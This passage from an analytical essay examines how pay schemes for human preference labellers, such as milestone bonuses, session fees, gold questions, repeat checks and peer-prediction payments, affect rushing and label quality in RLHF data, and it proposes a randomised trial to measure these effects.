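The milestone batches also involved fewer workers, each doing more of the essays. This is a drawback for a preference dataset, because fewer people's tastes determine the result. A bonus for reaching 200 labels would make that worse, but a bonus at 20 labels, with no further reward, might even out the contributions.

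There is no good evidence on whether people hurried as they approached a milestone. Difallah and colleagues measured accuracy in the butterfly job under rising bonuses and found that people who completed many tasks were on average as accurate as people who completed few. Those who did most of the batch never had very low accuracy, perhaps because people who were doing badly gave up early. But rising bonuses have no threshold, so this result doesn't show whether people hurry toward milestones. In the essay job, workers spent an average of 268 seconds per essay with milestones and 310 seconds without any bonus. The workers with milestones may have been rushing, or they may have become faster with practice, since people who stayed longest in the other jobs also tended to speed up.

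The quality of labels just after a milestone could also fall. The sixth essay paid 60 cents and the seventh only 20. Yin and colleagues studied how such a drop affects quality. Their workers did two similar tasks in a row, such as finding five differences between two pictures, with a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for a perfect result. The size of the bonus made no difference when it was the same for both tasks. But when it fell from 32 cents to 4, workers' scores on the second pair of pictures dropped by about 0.6 differences relative to those of workers offered 4 cents both times. A fall from 16 cents to 4 lowered scores by 0.3, and a fall from 8 to 4 had no clear effect.

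A labeller who has just collected a milestone bonus may feel the same disappointment at going back to 25 cents. Or they may see the bonus as a reward for the whole set, in which case they wouldn't think of 25 cents as a pay cut. The comparison is also loose because Yin and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers, whereas a milestone bonus depends on quantity.

It is hard to tell from public sources how often labelling companies paid volume bonuses in 2025 and 2026. One Outlier page mentions incentive payments on certain projects and refers contributors to each project's terms. Another, for digital marketing specialists, who can earn up to $40 an hour, advertises extra rewards for the quality of submissions. Neither page ties the money to a number of tasks. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit bankers, lawyers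 and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. A bonus for completing 50 comparisons would be odd in that kind of contract and fits better with general-purpose labelling at a piece rate.

### Hourly pay with a cap and fixed session fees

Hourly pay doesn't reward speed at any point in a session. In the planet study, workers paid by the minute spent an average of 35 seconds on each graph, while those paid per graph spent 21. The slower workers found 50% of the artificial dips, compared with 45% for the faster group, and more of their marks were correct. They did better even though they earned less, at $4.80 an hour compared with $5.58.

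The extra care raised the cost of each graph from 3.3 cents at the piece rate to about 4.6 cents at 8 cents a minute. Suppose that preference labels also cost 40% more by the hour, that piece-rate labellers choose the better answer 75% of the time, and that all errors are random. Hourly labellers would then need to choose the better answer about 80% of the time for the developer to learn as much from each dollar. Hurrying near a target lowers accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point, so preventing it wouldn't justify hourly pay by itself. The better argument for hourly pay is that a piece rate rewards haste on every label.

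Hourly pay gives people an incentive to work slowly or do nothing. Mao and colleagues warned workers after two minutes without activity and ended the session after three, but workers paid by the minute were still inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% for those paid per graph. A cap on hours limits both how much an idle worker can cost and how many labels one person can contribute. The cap makes many people stop at the same moment, but it gives them no reason to skim the last pairs before they reach it.

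A fixed fee encourages labellers to rush throughout a session if it pays for a set number of comparisons, but not if it pays for a set amount of time. At $10 for 40 comparisons, they can raise their hourly pay by finishing quickly, whereas at $10 for 40 minutes, working faster earns them nothing extra. Employers often set the first kind of fee by guessing how long the work will take, and *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) cites earlier research in which such fees overpaid workers by 168% in one case and underpaid them by 16% in another. For a job meant to take an hour, those errors would mean that workers finished in about 22 minutes or needed about 71.

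It examines a time limit as a remedy. In an image classification job, the researchers limited how long workers could view each picture and found that the limit affected performance less as they lengthened it. A limit on each comparison would be riskier, because two long responses can take much longer to read than two short ones, and people who ran out of time would have to judge by what they could see at a glance. A limit on the whole session avoids this, since labellers can spend longer on a long pair and do fewer pairs in total.

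### Three ways to pay $10 for 40 labels

Three of these schedules can be compared using the running example. The developer could pay 25 cents a label and keep the total on screen. It could pay $10 for 40 labels and nothing for fewer. Or it could pay $10 for a 40-minute session, and 25 cents a minute to anyone who leaves early. Suppose each label takes one minute and the nth label still takes n cents' worth of effort.

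| | 25 cents a label | $10 on completion | $10 session, pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from someone without a target | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Labels from someone with a $10 target | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Pay for leaving after 25 labels | $6.25 | Nothing | $6.25 |
| Reward for rushing the last two labels | Reaches $10 sooner | Reaches $10 sooner | None |
| Who has a reason to rush them | Mainly targeters | Everyone | Nobody |

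At 25 cents a label, labellers with an income target contribute more labels than others, and some may hurry as they approach $10. Both problems are small if only one labeller in ten has a target.

Payment on completion gets 40 labels from everyone who finishes, which removes the imbalance between targeters and others but creates a new one by excluding people who tire quickly. A labeller who finds each comparison a third more tiring would do 18 labels at 25 cents each, but wouldn't start a batch of 40 because the effort of finishing it, valued at almost $11, exceeds the $10 payment. If slow readers or older people are more likely to tire quickly, the developer loses their preferences and can't recover them by weighting the remaining labels.

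This schedule also gives everyone who continues the same reason to rush. After 38 labels, a labeller needs only two more to receive the whole $10. A worker who expects strict checks might become more careful at that point, with $10 to lose instead of 25 cents. Without checks, workers are tempted to click through. If everyone hurried the last two labels, and accuracy on those fell by 15 percentage points as in the earlier example, overall accuracy would fall by 0.75 points. That is ten times the loss if one labeller in ten did the same at a piece rate.

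The session fee removes the reward for rushing, but targeters still stay for the full 40 minutes while others leave after 25. Fast readers also supply more labels than slow readers, and someone who wants an easy $10 can sit idle. For a close evaluation, where a slight lean towards long answers could change the ranking, these problems are preferable to those of the piece rate, because weighting workers equally corrects for unequal numbers of labels and an inactivity rule catches the worst idling. For a large training set, the ordinary piece rate is probably good enough.

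### More output, or no shared threshold

Pay schedules that give people goals to reach produce more labels, but their thresholds can make people hurry. How many labels a developer should give up to avoid hurrying depends on the kind of error it causes. Suppose bulk payment in sets of ten brings in 16% more labels, as it did in Japan, but everyone hurries the tenth label of each set. If accuracy on that label drops from 75% to 60%, overall accuracy falls to 73.5%. The extra labels slightly more than make up for this if the errors are random, but they can't correct a shared tendency to favour longer answers.

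The gain in output may also leave workers worse off. In the example, a labeller without a target who does 25 labels at a piece rate earns $6.25 for $3.25 worth of effort, a net gain of $3.00. When offered $10 on completion, the same person does 40 labels for $8.20 worth of effort, a net gain of only $1.80. The work is still worth doing, but the developer gets the 15 extra labels by taking away the option to stop.

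Horton and Chilton advised designers to give people natural targets that would increase output, but added that such schemes might seem manipulative, could backfire and might be unethical. They compare working towards an earnings target to the sunk cost fallacy, since what someone has already earned has no bearing on whether the next task is worth doing. The comparison suggests a reason for their caution, because an employer who builds a pay schedule around this habit profits from what may be a mistake.

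When Ikeda and Bernstein described all the payment methods to the Japanese participants at the end and asked for a ranking, 62% put pay per task first, although it had produced fewer completed surveys than bulk payment. Some complained that leftover tasks counted for nothing under bulk payment, while others enjoyed it and compared it to a game. Ikeda and Bernstein point out that workers who mainly want money might be better off with the method they liked less, and suggest showing people the results before asking them to choose. Letting each labeller choose a schedule would respect these differences, but people who choose different schedules may also prefer different answers, as Hsieh and Kocielnik found with lotteries.

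Bulk payment doesn't seem to require secrecy, since Ikeda and Bernstein explained it to everyone before their study began and it still raised the response rate. They also propose paying people who leave early part of what they would have earned, which in effect makes bulk payment a lower piece rate with a milestone bonus. In the example, the developer could pay three-quarters of the usual rate, or 18.75 cents a label, to anyone who stopped before 40. A labeller without a target would be $1.67 better off after stopping at 18 labels and $1.80 better off after finishing, so would still finish. Someone called away after 30 labels would leave with about $5.63 instead of nothing. However, the threshold at 40 would still tempt labellers to skim the last few pairs.

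## Paying for careful labels, and testing a pay schedule

Changing the pay schedule can remove a reason to rush, but it doesn't reward careful reading. To reward it, a developer has to recognise a careful label, which is hard when most comparisons have no correct answer. The developer can judge care only indirectly, by mixing in pairs with an obvious answer, comparing labellers with each other, or showing a labeller the same pair twice.

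### Where quality bonuses have worked

The best evidence on bonuses comes from tasks that do have correct answers. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents to find spelling mistakes in an article, in which the researchers had planted 20. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Those who received the extra $1 unconditionally did just as well, although Mason and Watts had found that higher pay didn't make people more accurate. The conditional bonus cost less because many workers missed it, so the average payment was $0.97, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional bonus.

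Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar helped because workers feared rejection, so higher pay gave them more to lose. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of the effort, and the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. When the researchers promised the base payment to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer. A developer who guarantees a session fee could lose some care in the same way.

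A bonus of 5 cents did almost nothing, but across all the amounts, workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. The threshold for earning the bonus mattered less. Workers did about equally well when they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found, and a threshold of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers who needed only five mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who needed 25% of what others found, even though a quarter of 20 mistakes is also five. Those with the 25% threshold may have read more closely because they didn't know exactly how many mistakes they needed to find.

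A bonus also helped workers spot differences between pictures, but it had little or no effect on two transcription jobs. Workers copying handwriting were already 95% accurate, and those transcribing speakers with heavy accents got about 75% of the words right, however long they spent. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only where more effort produces better work. They suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better.

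A labelling company could run that pilot by checking whether people who spend longer reading a pair are more likely to make the same choice again later. I expect the link to be stronger for long factual answers, where a careful reader may catch an error, than for questions of tone. Ho and colleagues' workers each did one short job, so their results can't show how a bonus affects the decision to stop.

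### Gold questions for preferences

A gold question has a known answer. Because preferences are a matter of taste, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by Liu and colleagues, uses pairs on which almost everyone would agree. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to estimate the probability P that people prefer the first response, select the pairs with the largest |P − ½|, and suggest that experts then review the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Gold questions should also look like the rest of the work, or labellers will recognise them and work carefully only on those.

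Liu and colleagues tested this by asking 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular response, which is a common attention check in surveys. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

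| Type of gold question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated the two kinds of labeller better, but on seven pairs even the larger difference is less than one answer per person. With 45 people in each group, the advantage over instructions could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it and those who passed may have been more careful anyway. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers needed to score them, so we can learn little from the results about close pairs.

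A labeller who skims may still get an obvious pair right. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the correct response will often be the longer one, and a labeller who always picks the longer response will pass. The developer can prevent this by selecting gold questions so that the shorter response is correct half the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a related check, in which people compare responses from two models, one known to be better. This check needs the same precaution if the better model writes longer responses.

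Two gold questions are too few to judge one person. A labeller who guesses on a fifth of all pairs, and otherwise answers obvious ones correctly, will get both questions right 81% of the time, but would get all of 20 right only 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because workers can learn to recognise a small set.

If the developer places gold questions at random, they can also fall at the end of a session. With two gold questions among 40 labels, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is in the last two. A labeller who guesses on those two to reach $10 has about a 5% chance of losing the bonus. If the bonus is $5, hurrying costs the labeller 25 cents on average, or less if a glance is enough to answer correctly.

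### Showing someone the same pair twice

Many companies have an expert re-label some of a worker's pairs and count how often the two agree. But an expert has tastes too. Suppose that, when reading carefully, the labeller prefers the first response with probability p and the expert does so with probability p_e. If the labeller is careful on a share η of pairs and guesses on the rest, Liu and colleagues show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that for a given pair

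$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a careful labeller and an expert would each choose the more popular response in a pair 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs. A labeller who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees with the expert on 60%. A developer would need about 3,000 checks on one person to tell those rates apart reliably. Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test, which used the true preference probabilities, would take 100 to 500 checks per labeller on three of the four datasets they studied. A company that could pay for that many expert judgements could have the experts do the labelling instead.

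Checks against an expert also favour labellers who share the expert's taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI recruited labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time received a "soft" rejection. OpenAI acknowledged that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. A developer who wants the preferences of a wider public can't use the same filter.

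Liu and colleagues instead recommend repeating pairs, which compares labellers only with themselves. This works better the more consistent careful labellers are. Their main calibration of pay contracts assumes that a careful labeller gives the same answer 99% of the time. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people favoured the same response only 68% of the time. If careful labellers are only that consistent, a developer needs about 18 times as many repeats to measure η equally well. Even then, each repeat would carry about twice as much information as the expert check in the example.

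A more serious weakness of the method is that a labeller can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent, so paying for consistency could encourage the most damaging shortcut. A developer should at least check whether its most consistent labellers also favour length or formatting unusually often.

Dismissing inconsistent people has a drawback too. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the least consistent annotators from its data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have been careless, while others may have had no settled opinion. Projects already select people for consistency. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used three annotators for all its human labelling, chosen in a pilot partly because their answers were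 self-consistent.

### Turning checks into pay

Liu and colleagues also ask how a developer should base pay on these checks. In their model, the developer announces a contract, and the labeller then chooses how careful to be by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The developer can't observe care directly. It sees only whether the labels matched on n repeated pairs, so pay depends partly on luck. Labellers who dislike risk need extra money to accept that, which leaves the developer worse off than if it could observe care and pay for the level it wanted.

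This loss depends on the form of the contract. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra sum if at least a certain number of pairs match, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of pairs that match, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Increasing the number of repeats from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its previous size with a bonus contract and to 25% with a linear one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

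The bonus does worse because labellers adjust their effort to the threshold. As the number of checks grows, a careful labeller becomes almost certain to pass, and so can save effort by being only slightly more careful than the threshold requires. Doing so leaves a real chance of failing, so some of the risk remains. Linear pay doesn't create this incentive because it has no threshold.

This model doesn't fit labellers with earnings targets well. It assumes that the value of money changes smoothly, but for these labellers the value of a dollar drops abruptly at $10. It also fixes the number of labels, so labellers can't choose when to stop, and it assumes that a person is equally careful on every pair. A labeller who hurries only at the end violates that last assumption, but the hurrying barely changes an average over the session.

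Suppose the developer pays $4 multiplied by the match rate, and careful labellers match 75% of the time and so earn $3. A labeller who guesses on the last two of 40 labels lowers their expected match rate by 1.25 percentage points and loses 5 cents, which is probably too little to deter anyone from guessing. Checking more often near round totals would make the penalty larger. It wouldn't matter much if labellers noticed, since they would then take more care there.

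### Paying for agreement with other labellers

A developer can compare labellers with one another and pay them when they agree, instead of hiring experts. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction. The simplest version pays a small sum whenever two labellers choose the same response, but then everyone can earn the maximum by always choosing the response shown first.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adds a penalty so that labellers can't profit by all picking the response in the first position. Suppose a labeller compares responses A and B to the same prompt. One peer compares a third response, C, with B, and another compares C with A. If the labeller prefers A to B, then A is probably good and B is probably bad, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The labeller who chose A earns a bonus if the first peer chose C over B, and pays a penalty if the second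 peer chose C over A. If everyone picks the response in the first position, the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

For example, if A, C and B have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, C beats B 62% of the time and beats A 38% of the time. With a bonus and penalty of 10 cents each, on average a labeller who chooses A gains about 2.4 cents, one who chooses B loses the same amount, and one who flips a coin gains nothing.

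Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extend payment by agreement to rankings of several responses. They compare a labeller's ranking with those of other labellers. The score is the number of pairs of responses that both people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders. Four responses make six pairs, so two people who disagree about one pair score 5 − 1 = 4.

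Earlier theories mostly assumed that people maximise their average pay, which a targeter may not do. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the other labellers report honestly, then for any sum w,

$$\Pr(\text{pay} \ge w \mid \text{honest ranking}) \ge \Pr(\text{pay} \ge w \mid \text{any other ranking})$$

Someone who needs 30 cents to reach $10 therefore has the best chance of getting it by reporting their honest ranking. But this result is about what people report once they have formed an opinion, and doesn't show that they will put in the effort to form one.

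Both schemes also assume one underlying order of quality, which everyone perceives with some error. Under that assumption, a labeller's own preference is the best guide to what others will say. The assumption fails when labellers know their taste is unusual, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that paying for agreement can then lead those labellers to hide what they think.

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer longer answers, and each match with a random peer pays 10 cents. A labeller who prefers concise answers earns an average of 4 cents a label by being honest and 6 cents by choosing the longer answer. Over 40 labels, honesty costs that person 80 cents. If everyone in the minority chose the higher pay, every label would favour the longer answer. Someone hurrying to reach $10 would have even more reason to choose it, because doing so is both quicker and better paid.

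Chen and colleagues recommend shuffling and rephrasing the responses so that labellers can't coordinate by choosing the one in a given position. Labellers could still coordinate on length, which shuffling doesn't hide, and rephrasing could change the qualities they are supposed to judge. Chen and colleagues tested their payment scheme on simulated rankings and on people's rankings of sushi, where differences in taste are also common, but not on AI outputs. Until someone tests it on AI outputs, payment by agreement seems better suited to questions with a factual answer than to questions of style.

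### How a bonus could affect an earnings target

Any bonus for accuracy makes earnings less predictable, which could make it harder for labellers to tell when they've reached an earnings target. Suppose a labeller earns 20 cents a label plus $2 for passing the checks, and expects to make $10 from 40 labels. If the platform announces the result after the session, the labeller doesn't know whether the 40th label brings the total to $8 or $10. Some people will count the bonus in advance and others won't, so they will stop at different points.

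It is safer to announce the result at the end of the session than during it. A labeller who learns at label 30 that the bonus is gone needs 50 labels instead of 40 to reach $10, and no longer has a bonus to lose by rushing. Others will leave, as most workers did in the image-description experiment when they could see that they had fallen below the required accuracy.

An uncertain bonus might also create targets, because in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a target affects people only when their pay is uncertain. No experiment seems to have measured whether a quality bonus blurs more targets than it creates.

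### A randomised trial

A platform could test these effects by randomly assigning labellers to one of two pay schedules. Half would earn 25 cents a label for up to 80 labels. The other half would get $20 for an 80-minute session, or 25 cents a minute if they left early. Workers in both groups would reach $10 halfway through and could keep working. Only half the workers in each group would see their running total.

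Workers shouldn't be able to choose their group. Ho and colleagues prevented this in one experiment by paying people 5 cents to join a contact list, then assigning them at random and showing each person only one version of the job. The rules for rejecting work should be the same in every group, since guaranteeing payment can itself make workers less careful.

The trial also has to distinguish workers who are aiming for $10 from workers who are tired after 40 labels. Researchers could pay a random $1, $2 or $3 for the same short training task, so that workers on the piece rate would reach $10 after 36, 32 or 28 further labels. Workers aiming for $10 should stop or hurry after fewer labels if they were paid more for the training, whereas tired workers would stop after about the same number. The training payment should be for work because the Kenyan drivers didn't count lottery winnings towards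 their targets. To be fair to workers who were paid less for the training, the researchers could pay them the difference after the trial.

They would then compare how many sessions end just past $10 with how many end at neighbouring totals. The next day, they would ask each worker to judge ten pairs again for a fixed fee, five from early in the session and five from the very end. By then they would know where each session ended, and the worker would have no total to chase. They would also compare how often people chose the longer response early and late in the session.

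| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sessions bunch just past $10, but care stays the same | Targets change who supplies the labels, not their quality |
| On the piece rate, consistency falls just before $10, wherever $10 comes | Labellers hurry towards a target |
| Consistency is lower throughout on the piece rate | Payment per label rewards haste in general |
| Consistency falls late in both pay groups | Labellers get tired |
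| Late labels favour longer responses | Labellers take a shortcut instead of guessing |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in self-consistency from 75% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about 1,250 repeated pairs in each pay group. Labels from the same person resemble each other, so the real number is higher. If m is the number of repeated pairs per worker and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number grows by a factor of

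$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five late pairs per worker and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.2, so the trial would need 1,500 pairs from 300 workers in each pay group, or 600 workers altogether. If they earned an average of $10 in the session and $2.50 the next day, the trial would cost about $7,500 before platform fees. Testing whether a visible total changes the effect of the pay schedule would take about four times as many workers.

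A trial of this size could detect only fairly widespread hurrying. If hurried labels are coin flips, a fall from 75% to 70% means labellers are guessing on a fifth of their late pairs. If one labeller in ten has a target and guesses on all five late pairs, the average falls only to 72.5%. Detecting that would take nearly 1,200 workers in each pay group and cost about $29,000.

A shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, would be easier to detect. Suppose careful labellers choose the longer response 60% of the time, and a fifth of late labels are hurried and use this shortcut. The longer response would then be chosen 68% of the time, a rise the researchers could detect with about 570 late labels per group, before adjusting for multiple labels from the same worker. Self-consistency would fall by only 3 points, because a labeller choosing carefully the next day would often pick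 the longer response too. The researchers should therefore decide in advance to report both measures, along with the totals and the number of late labels they will examine.
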